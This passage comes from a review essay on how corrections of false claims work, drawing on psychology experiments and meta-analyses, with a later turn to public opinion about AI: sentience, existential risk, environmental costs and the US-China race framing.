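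Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. The corrected group gave 21.7 of its 60 points to answers involving the false claim, and the control group gave 15.8. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

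(21.7 − 15.8) ÷ 8.55 ≈ 0.69

That is less than half of the 1.52 they give for the original experiment, and with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. The false claim shifted answers by about one point in ten on each question. The effect is real, but the correction still had some influence on people's reasoning.

### A gap in the story or a missing memory

One explanation is that people understand an event by working out what caused what. A reader who learns that the gas cylinders were never there may go on using the false claim because they have no other explanation for the explosions.

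Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested this explanation in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. In one version of the story, the paint and gas were for sale in a shop across the street, where they could not easily have caused the fire. Most students remembered the paint and gas when asked, but gave an average of only 1.13 answers consistent with them, compared with 3.40 from students who had read that the paint and gas were in the closet and then that they were not. To influence the students' answers, an idea had to explain something as well as be remembered.

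A second experiment, with 81 students, gave some readers a new explanation for the fire. Firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which suggested arson.

| What students read about the closet | Answers consistent with paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| It held paint and gas | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| It held paint and gas; later, it was empty | 4.14 | 3.71 |
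| It held paint and gas; later, it was empty and there were signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| It was empty from the start, and there were signs of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain denial had almost no effect. Students given arson as a replacement explanation relied on the false claim only slightly more than people who had never read it. But they still mentioned the paint and gas almost as often as the other students who had read about them. That count includes their summaries of the story, so some mentions may be retelling rather than reasoning.

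The rival explanation is that people don't recall the correction when they need it. On this account, a question about explosions reminds them of the gas cylinders but not of the correction. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) describes an asymmetry in memory: thinking of the correction automatically brings back the claim it corrects, but thinking of the claim doesn't necessarily bring back the correction.

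If people keep relying on a false claim because rejecting it leaves a gap in their explanation of an event, a correction should supply another cause. If the problem is that they recall the claim without its correction, whoever writes the correction should restate the claim next to it and repeat both, so that readers firmly associate the two.

Some of Johnson and Seifert's own results are hard to reconcile with the retrieval explanation. Students who learned of the arson remembered the correction less often than those who got the plain denial (75% versus 95%), but they also used the false claim less. The high recall in these experiments doesn't rule the explanation out, though, because someone may remember a correction when asked for it on a questionnaire and still not think of it while trying to explain an explosion.

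The evidence that a replacement cause helps is also weaker than the table suggests. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave the same story to 78 American adults online. This time the plain correction clearly worked, and adding arson as the cause made no clear difference. The results were nearly three times as likely if the two corrections were equally good as if they were not, which statisticians regard as weak evidence. Every message stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, and Laurent and colleagues suggest that slower reading helps people absorb a correction. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reviews the wider research and still favours refutations that offer another explanation over bare retractions.

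It still makes sense to supply a replacement for a false belief when one exists. There was one for the garbled dialogue of Facebook's chatbots, but not for the 95% figure on failed AI pilots.

Another, simpler possibility is that some people remember a correction but don't believe it. A suspicious reader of the warehouse story might wonder whether somebody had emptied the closet. People who distrust Facebook could likewise have doubted its researchers when they denied having panicked. Repeating the correction or supplying a replacement cause would not help much in these cases, because the reader distrusts the source.

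### What the averages show

Meta-analyses of correction studies, which average the results of many studies, measure two quantities that invented scores can illustrate. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they believe that Facebook shut down its chatbots out of fear. Those who never heard the story average 30, those who heard it average 70, and those who heard it and then a correction average 50.

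The *correction effect* is how far the correction lowered belief, which is 70 − 50 = 20. The *persistence effect* is how much higher belief remains than among people who never heard the story, which is 50 − 30 = 20. Together they make up the 40 points that the story added.

Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 experimental samples with 6,878 participants and found large effects of both kinds. The next year Walter and Murphy averaged correction effects and reported r = 0.35. Here r is the correlation between receiving a correction and believing the claim less. When the groups are of equal size, it converts to d by the formula

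d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

which gives about 0.75. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, looked at what corrections leave behind. Across 32 studies and 6,527 people they found a lingering effect of only r = 0.05 in size, or d of about 0.10.

| Meta-analysis | Correction effect (d) | Persistence effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
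| Walter and Murphy, 2018 | about 0.75 | – |
| Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020 | – | about 0.10 |

Researchers agree that corrections reduce false beliefs but usually don't eliminate them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, reaches the same conclusion. But the two teams averaged different sets of studies, and one team's estimate of how much belief remains is at least seven times the other's. Probably no single number describes how much of a false claim survives, because that depends on the claim, the correction and how researchers ask about it.

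In the 2017 analysis, studies with more detailed corrections had larger correction effects but also larger persistence effects, which Chan and colleagues call surprising. The two effects add up to the original effect of the false claim, so both can be larger only if the claim was more convincing to begin with. Researchers may have written their most detailed corrections for their most elaborate falsehoods, in which case the detail did not cause the persistence. This explanation is tentative because many studies measure only one of the two effects.

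The factors that Walter and Tukachinsky found to help or hinder corrections are more useful here than their average effect. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked worse when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had met it repeatedly, and when time had passed before the correction. Karen Hao's correction of her own water figure had the advantage of coming from the source. The claim that America is in a race with China for AGI has all three disadvantages, because cabinet members and company heads have been making versions of it for years. However, these findings come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once, so other differences between the studies may explain them.

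### The dispute over science misinformation

In June 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who had worked on the 2017 analysis, published another analysis, this time of false claims in science. It covered 75 studies and 245 effects after they corrected some coding mistakes. They reported in the abstract that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

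The 0.11 is less discouraging than it sounded for anyone who corrects false claims about a technology, because it averages correction effects, counted as positive, with persistence effects, counted as negative. In the example of Facebook's chatbots, the correction effect is +20 and the persistence effect is −20, so the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of what the false story had added.

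In *Meaningless Means #4*, on the research methods blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientist Simmons (2025) similarly compares the problem to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

Simmons used the published data to separate the two kinds of result. The correction effect was 0.48 and the persistence effect was −0.39, both clearly different from zero. He warned readers not to cite either number, because the studies are too different to average even within one category and some may be invalid. His figures are good evidence that pooling hid two opposite results, but they don't reliably measure how well corrections of science claims work.

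Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), published in the same journal as the analysis. They called the pooling "inappropriate" and calculated that 35% of the papers citing the analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended pooling the correction and persistence effects in *Reply to*, published alongside the critique. They say they never claimed that corrections have no effect, and they give a separate correction effect of 0.39. They were mainly interested in what makes corrections work better or worse, and only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so pooling let them use all the data. They also found signs of selective publication. Correction studies seemed to be missing cases where the correction failed, and persistence studies cases where little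 persisted. These distortions roughly offset each other when the two effects were pooled.

The last point deserves more attention, but it doesn't justify using the average. If researchers tend to publish whichever effect they were looking for, both separate estimates are probably too large. They would still have opposite signs, and few readers will interpret their average correctly.

The reply itself gets this wrong when it states that a negative average would signal a backfire, meaning that the correction strengthened the false belief. The second row below shows why this is incorrect.

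| Invented case | Never heard the claim | Heard it | Heard it and the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction removes half | 30 | 70 | 50 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Correction removes a quarter | 30 | 70 | 60 | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Correction backfires | 30 | 70 | 80 | −10 | −50 | −30 |

In the second case belief fell by ten points, and the average is still negative.

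The two sides also disagree about how many papers misinterpreted Chan and Albarracín's result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52, and Chan and Albarracín counted six. Much of the gap comes from the word "debunking", which Chan and Albarracín use for the pooled measure and most readers take to mean correcting. For example, one paper treated the result as confirming "the ineffectiveness of the intervention". Butler and colleagues counted this as a misinterpretation, but Chan and Albarracín disagree because the paper was referring to the debunking effect, not the correction effect.

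Ordinary readers can't be expected to notice that distinction, and some experts evidently don't. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024) states that efforts to debunk claims about COVID-19 and climate change "were overall not successful", and uses this to introduce the case for warning people in advance instead.

Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) checked the original analysis for the Institute for Replication in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and found that the pooled effect became statistically significant under other methods. This further weakens the headline, though even a pooled effect of exactly zero would not have meant that corrections fail.

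### Repetition and the fear of backfire

Repetition alone can make a statement seem true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated each time, whether they were true or false. Knowledge protects people only partly. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed that repetition raised belief even in statements people knew enough to reject, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots.

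This is the best experimental support for the idea that repetition has made "we are in a race with China" more convincing. But the increases in belief are usually modest, and repetition can also persuade people for a legitimate reason, since hearing a claim from many officials is some evidence for it if they reached it independently.

Fact-checks have to repeat the claim they correct, so the illusory truth effect raised the worry that people might forget the correction and remember the familiar claim as true. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) describes how this worry spread and how later experiments failed to reproduce the backfire. The advice to avoid repeating false claims has since reversed. Connor Desai and Reimers cite work in which corrections that explicitly restated the false claim reduced its influence more than corrections that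 avoided it, as the retrieval explanation would predict.

It is less clear how a correction affects people who have never seen the claim. In two of Connor Desai and Reimers' experiments, the control group never read the original claim that the closet held paint and gas. It read only the correction, which mentioned that the closet had "reportedly" contained them. These participants used the paint and gas in their answers as often as people who had also read the original claim. The correction may have given them the idea. Alternatively, as Laurent and colleagues point out, it may have worked so well in the other group that the claim no longer had any effect. A third group that never read about paint or gas would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Until this is settled, a newspaper has some reason to hesitate before debunking a story that few of its readers have seen.

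A different kind of backfire involves political loyalty. In a well-known 2010 study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested more than 10,000 participants on 52 issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely, and did not find it. People of all persuasions generally moved towards the facts. Backfire may still happen occasionally, but nobody can produce it reliably, so the risk of it is a bad reason to leave a false claim about AI uncorrected.

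These experiments don't address the kind of backfire that Anthis and colleagues describe, in which a warning about superintelligence excites investors. Those investors believe the warning but draw a different conclusion from it.

### Attitudes and competing framings

Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily undo the feelings it caused. In experiments published in 2016, Emily Thorson had people read a damaging claim about a fictional political candidate, immediately followed by a correction. Participants accepted the correction but still liked the candidate less than people who had never seen the claim did. Thorson calls these lingering effects *belief echoes*. She suggests that the bad feeling may outlast the belief that caused it, or that people may reason that a candidate who attracts such accusations has probably done something wrong.

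*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reviews later experiments with mixed results. In some, a retracted accusation continued to affect people's impressions of the accused, and in others it did not. One proposed reason is that an accusation lingers when it fits the other things people know about the person. If so, this effect should be strong in arguments about AI companies, because most people already know plenty about them. A reader who accepts that the Cerrillos data centre would not have used a thousand times as much water as the residents may still think worse of Google, and could have good reasons to.

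Most of these experiments concern a single claim that is true or false, but Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied framings in work published in 2007. They gave people various combinations of arguments about limiting urban growth or about letting an extremist group hold a rally, having first asked other people to judge which arguments were strong. A strong framing influenced opinions more than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often. When participants saw two opposing strong framings, the effects tended to offset each other, leaving opinions closer to what they would have been without either.

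In 2010 Chong and Druckman presented people with opposing messages at different times. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the first had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

This suggests that critics of the race framing can achieve only so much by denying it. Saying "China isn't racing to AGI" rejects a claim without offering another account of AI. Grace's image of cities hauling in wooden horses before they know what is inside gives people another way to think about going fast. The 2010 results also suggest that someone has to keep offering that alternative, since the effect of an essay read in spring will have faded by the time an official warns about China in autumn. However, a "strong" framing in these experiments was one that people found persuasive, which doesn't make it accurate.

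### Correction by conversation with an AI model

A language model can address the particular reason someone has for believing a claim, which a printed correction can't do. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, then had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction persisted two months later. Few other interventions have done as well with people already committed to a claim.

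In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether this would hold when politics was involved. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each participant discussed one such view with ChatGPT, again for three rounds.

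Beforehand, a quarter of the participants read nothing. Another quarter read that AI systems can have biases that developers try to correct. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and half of these also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points in the group that read nothing and by 0.86 in the group that saw the photograph. The stronger warning had therefore cut the persuasive effect by 28%:

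(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.28

Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be between 16% and 40%. The milder warning produced a 23% reduction. The share of people who completely abandoned their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The 28% may be an underestimate. Everyone in the experiment started out agreeing at least moderately with a mistaken view, and everyone had a conversation about it. People who score high once tend to score closer to the average the next time, so some would probably have given a lower second rating without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the drop in both groups, the effect of persuasion fell from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

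Participants who saw the photograph wrote more than those who read nothing, and argued more, rather than tuning out a chatbot they thought was biased. Another language model judged how much they argued by comparing transcripts in pairs. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally.

Even after the stronger warning, the conversation shifted people's views by most of a point, a large change for three exchanges. But the warning was only a few sentences and a picture, whereas politicians can repeat their warnings every day. A chatbot that corrects claims about AI has a further disadvantage, which DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test, because the company behind it has a commercial interest in the answer. Readers would be right to consider that interest when ChatGPT tells them that it uses little electricity.

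### From one false claim to a public argument

The warehouse experiments support the memory explanation for why discredited ideas persist. Participants had no personal or partisan stake in believing in the gas cylinders, yet they kept using them to explain the fire after the correction. A false story about AI could therefore persist even if it served no one's interests. But the experiments don't show that memory is the main reason such stories persist in Washington, where the people repeating a claim may have staff who have read the rebuttals.

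Most participants in this research are students or people paid a few dollars to take part online. Treasury secretaries and technology executives differ from them in knowledge, motive and who can contradict them. The few field experiments on legislators are a better guide to elite discourse.

The false claims used in the laboratory are also usually new to participants, who have no prior opinion about the closet. But people come to a story about a conscious chatbot after decades of films about conscious machines. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, Walter and Murphy's analysis implies that corrections may be 60% less effective against real claims than against invented ones.

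In a typical experiment, people read a correction once and answer questions within the hour. Outside the laboratory, they keep encountering the false claim. Manish Tewari repeated the story of Facebook's shutdown nine years after it was first corrected, and no laboratory study has followed participants for nearly that long. A few have followed them beyond the first day. Costello's experiment did so for two months. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later.

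Experimenters also make sure that everyone in the correction group receives the correction, which fact-checkers can't do. If most people who heard that Moltbook's agents had founded a religion never saw the articles about who was really posting, then neither a gap in the story nor a failure of retrieval explains why they still believe it. A better-written correction wouldn't help unless it reached them.

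Finally, in these experiments the experimenter knows the truth and it doesn't change, so the more firmly people hold on to the correction, the better. Corrections about AI go out of date, as those about energy use did. If people went on believing one long after it had stopped being true, that would count as a complete success in a study of lasting correction.

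## What the public believes about AI and how it responds to new information

Most Americans do not believe that sentient AI already exists, even after decades of films about it. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 1,099 adults, in which 17% said that sentient robots or AI systems exist, 45% said they do not, and 38% were not sure.

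The Sentience Institute found 18% in the 2021 round of the same survey. Between the two rounds, Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA made headlines and ChatGPT became widely known. Neither the stories nor the corrections seem to have changed the total much, though shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Both rounds came before Moltbook and Dawkins's essay on Claude.

### How the question changes the answer

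For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. In May 2024 they asked both groups for the probability, instead of a yes or no, that any AI system already had subjective experience. They defined this as having a point of view on the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities.

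Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is conscious would probably answer "no" or "not sure" to a yes-or-no question, but could be counted in a majority that believes in conscious AI if asked for a rating instead. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted everyone who chose a number above 1 as attributing some degree of consciousness to it, which came to 67%. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites this study as one in which most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious, which is a much stronger statement.

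The format of a question also affects forecasts of conscious AI. Dreksler and colleagues gave some people a date and asked for a probability. The median answers for 2100 were 70% among researchers and 60% among the public. They gave others a probability and asked for a date. The median dates for a 90% chance were 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The second format did not allow the answer "never", which may have made conscious AI seem more certain. However, when the team fitted a curve to each person's answers, the typical forecasts from the two formats did not clearly differ.

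Support for a ban varies even more between surveys. Pauketat and colleagues found that 66% of Americans would ban the development of sentient AI, while 31% of the public in Dreksler's survey agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience. The first figure includes people who "somewhat agree" and leaves out those with no opinion. The samples and wording also differ, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

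AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts overall, but they disagreed about which tasks require consciousness. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any task on the list. This disagreement could matter more than the gap between 1% and 5%. People who think only a conscious being can do such work may conclude that AI is conscious once it does the work well, even if no journalist says so. A correction for them would have to explain why ability and experience are separate questions. Most of the corrections about Facebook's chatbots and LaMDA did not attempt this.

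### Belief or a manner of speaking

A person who says "my chatbot cares about me" may not believe it. Peters, a philosopher, lists ten attitudes that could explain such a remark, from pretence to delusion. Replika, a companion chatbot, is an example of pretence. Its makers advertise it as an empathetic friend that cares, but a help page on their website says it is not a sentient being. A user might also talk about a chatbot's feelings the way people talk about a cartoon character's, or to show loyalty to an online community. Someone else might treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without having decided whether it is.

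Survey answers have the same problem. Respondents who often read that chatbots "understand" and "feel" may give the answer they think the researcher expects. Peters notes that the studies so far have relied entirely on self-reports, so they can't distinguish these attitudes.

To find out whether an answer expresses a belief, a researcher could check whether the person also reasons and acts on it. If people call their chatbot conscious, the researcher could see whether they hesitate to delete it, and whether they change their answer after learning how Lemoine's questions steered LaMDA's answers. Only some of these people hold a belief that evidence could correct. Telling a user who is playing along that the chatbot has no feelings would correct nothing, because the user doesn't believe it has any.

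### Whether stories of extinction distract from present harms

People who worry about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, have often complained that talk of human extinction distracts from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

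In each experiment, participants read either five headlines with their opening lines or nothing. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

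The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. On a 1-to-5 scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If this distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing.

| Experiment (2024) | Rating of present harms | Change | Adjusted p-value |
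|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would probably pass the usual 5% test even if the headlines had no effect. Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

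This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or job losses. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of seeing such headlines for months. All three experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat and colleagues gave their survey to both Prolific users and a nationally representative sample, and the two groups' answers differed on 82% of the questions. People on Prolific saw less risk in AI, and differences in age, politics or experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap. Random assignment still makes the comparison between Hoes and Gilardi's groups fair, but the effects could be larger or smaller among the general public.

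Critics can reply that their concern went beyond the public. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* warned about distracting "regulators, the public and other AI researchers". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

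The critics are right that how people rate two dangers is a different question from how institutions divide their resources between them. A participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns six to catastrophic risks has only four left for everything else. Budgets, hearing schedules and lists of research grants would be better evidence of this trade-off than ratings.

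The critics would still have to show that talk of extinction caused any such shift. In one version of their argument, such talk creates hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the hype and investment, which is that ChatGPT drew in investors and also made people worry. Hoes herself drew a limited conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

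Hoes's result also pleased people she might not have expected it to please. She had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects strongly to the phrase but accepts the finding, and remarks that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

### Messages about AI's environmental effects

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans on Prolific either one of four short texts or no text. Two texts were positive, reporting that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. The two negative texts compared AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. In each pair, one text credited a scientific source and the other a news article.

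Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows how much each message shifted the average answer compared with people who read nothing. A positive number means more of whatever the row describes.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| *Belief:* AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| *Policy:* stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (unclear) | +5.4 |
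| *Policy:* subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| *Intention:* use chatbots more | −0.6 (unclear) | −9.3 |
| *Intention:* buy a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (unclear) |
| *Preference:* AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3 (unclear) |

Beliefs about the environment changed most. People who read nothing averaged 8.5, which is slightly positive, while those who read the negative message averaged clearly below zero. That message also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Every text lowered people's ratings of how well informed they were, perhaps because it introduced a side of the subject they had not considered.

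Policy preferences moved less. The group that read nothing already averaged 41.7 in favour of stricter environmental rules, and the negative message added only about five points, compared with a 29-point change in belief. A correction that completely undid the negative message might therefore reduce support for the rules very little. This fits Molly Taft's suspicion that many people who object to AI's water use have other reasons for objecting. The positive message had a stronger effect on support for subsidies, probably because both the message and the subsidies concerned energy in buildings. The negative message's effect on support for subsidies disappeared when the researchers stopped adjusting for participants' characteristics.

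The results for intended behaviour are less consistent. The negative text, which named ChatGPT, put people off using chatbots but not AI thermostats. The positive text made AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines more attractive, and it also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, although it had not mentioned chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people lump different technologies together under the name "AI". Participants only stated their intentions and did not have to buy anything.

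Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. But the two versions differed by only a few words, and both sources were fairly respectable. A text from an AI company or a politician might have had a different effect.

The figures in the negative text came from de Vries's 2023 article, which also helped to spread the estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request. According to the text, adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much as Ireland. De Vries assumed nine billion searches a day, so this comes to almost 9 Wh per search, about 37 times what Google reported in August 2025 for a median text prompt. Brodeur and colleagues may not have had Google's figure in time. If another group had read the old figure followed by the new one, the experiment would also have shown how well a correction works.

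### The public and the race with China

Americans want their country to lead in AI, though polls differ on how much. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question in June 2026, with answers in words, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Much of the difference comes from which answers each organisation included in its headline figure. A rating of 6 is barely above the middle of RAND's scale, and only 37% chose 10.

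People can want their country to lead in AI and still want rules for it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research poll in which American voters had to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Respondents to another American survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, rated American dominance as very important but still preferred multinational or public-private oversight of AI to oversight by the US government alone.

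These polls measure the opinions of people who have been hearing about the race for years, so they can't show whether the race framing has made people less willing to regulate AI or cooperate with China. That would take an experiment in which only some participants read the framing, and there seems to be no large published one from 2025 or 2026 that measures either outcome. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment from December 2025 in which people compared proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in their aim, in who would lead the regulation and in whether it was national or international, but the researchers did not vary whether participants read about a race.

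The nearest precedent is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had Americans read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of an arms race leading to catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article clearly changed agreement with more military investment in AI, reducing it by 27%. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation with China.

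But every participant first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". Even the group that got no article had therefore read the race framing, so the experiment could only compare different responses to it. The official's call to stay ahead may have had little effect because everyone had just read something similar.

More recent work comes close without answering the question:

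- Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, told 199 Americans that a technology belonged to their own country, a friendly one or a competitor. People were least willing to encourage the use of a competitor's advanced technology, but this concerns foreign products and not how fast America should build its own. It was a pilot for a study of 2,200 people in each of the two countries.
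- America's New Majority Project, a polling group linked to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked people the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. No comparison group answered twice without the reminder, and people may have guessed what the pollster was looking for.
- *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people who considered an AI-driven crisis between nations. Their estimate of the chance that the United States and China would move most AI research into a joint project rose from 13% to 20%. This is a forecast, and someone can expect cooperation without wanting it.

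### Experiments that correct a claim

In almost all of these experiments, researchers *present* a framing, telling participants that AI is dangerous, wasteful or part of a contest, and see what changes. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, also took this approach and found more support for AI after a "social progress" text than after one about Pandora's box. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), likewise tested messages about extinction and everyday harms on 1,063 people. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger programme, with 8,255 participants, that looked for effective ways to talk about AI.

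To test a correction, researchers have to show people a false claim and then correct it for some of them, as psychologists have done with the warehouse fire story. No one seems to have completed such an experiment on the claims that Facebook shut down its chatbots out of fear, that China is racing to AGI, or that 95% of AI pilots fail.

Abel and Kalra (2026) registered a trial, *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, that could partly test whether information corrects false beliefs about AI's energy use. They planned to recruit 1,400 people on Prolific and divide them into three equal groups. One would read about local effects such as water shortages near data centres, one would learn how much energy different AI tasks use, and one would be a control group. The energy information could correct someone who believes that every text query uses a lot of energy. But participants won't have read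 that false claim first, so the trial can't separate correcting an old belief from teaching something new. The researchers also planned to observe whether participants used AI in a task, which is better evidence of behaviour than stated intentions. They expected to finish collecting data by the end of May 2026 and have not posted results in the registry.

For the race framing, a useful experiment would assign people at random to one of four groups:

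1. The first group reads nothing about a race.
2. The second reads an official's warning that China is ahead in AI and that America must hurry.
3. The third reads the same warning, followed by a correction with figures on computing power and model quality.
4. The fourth reads the warning, followed by a different account of the problem, such as Grace's image of cities hauling in wooden horses.

The claim that China is ahead in AI is a good one to correct because it is common and researchers can measure much of it. Pew found that three times as many Americans named China as named the United States when asked which country was more advanced in AI, though many were unsure. By the available estimates, the United States has far more computing power and its best models are some months ahead. The correction might reassure people that America has time to be careful. It might equally persuade them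 that the race is going well and worth continuing, and the correction would then strengthen the race framing.

The choice of questions would matter as much as the texts. In a YouGov (2026) poll that spring, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 4% wanted less, so a general question leaves little room for support to rise. It would be better to ask about a specific policy, such as a safety test that delays American products by six months or a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Zhang and Dafoe called in 2019 for research on how accurate information about the two countries' abilities affects public opinion, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on this.

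## Field experiments on legislators and officials

Unlike survey respondents, who lose nothing by giving a wrong answer, legislators who repeat a false claim may lose votes or the trust of colleagues. But they may lose just as much by dropping a claim that their party still makes.

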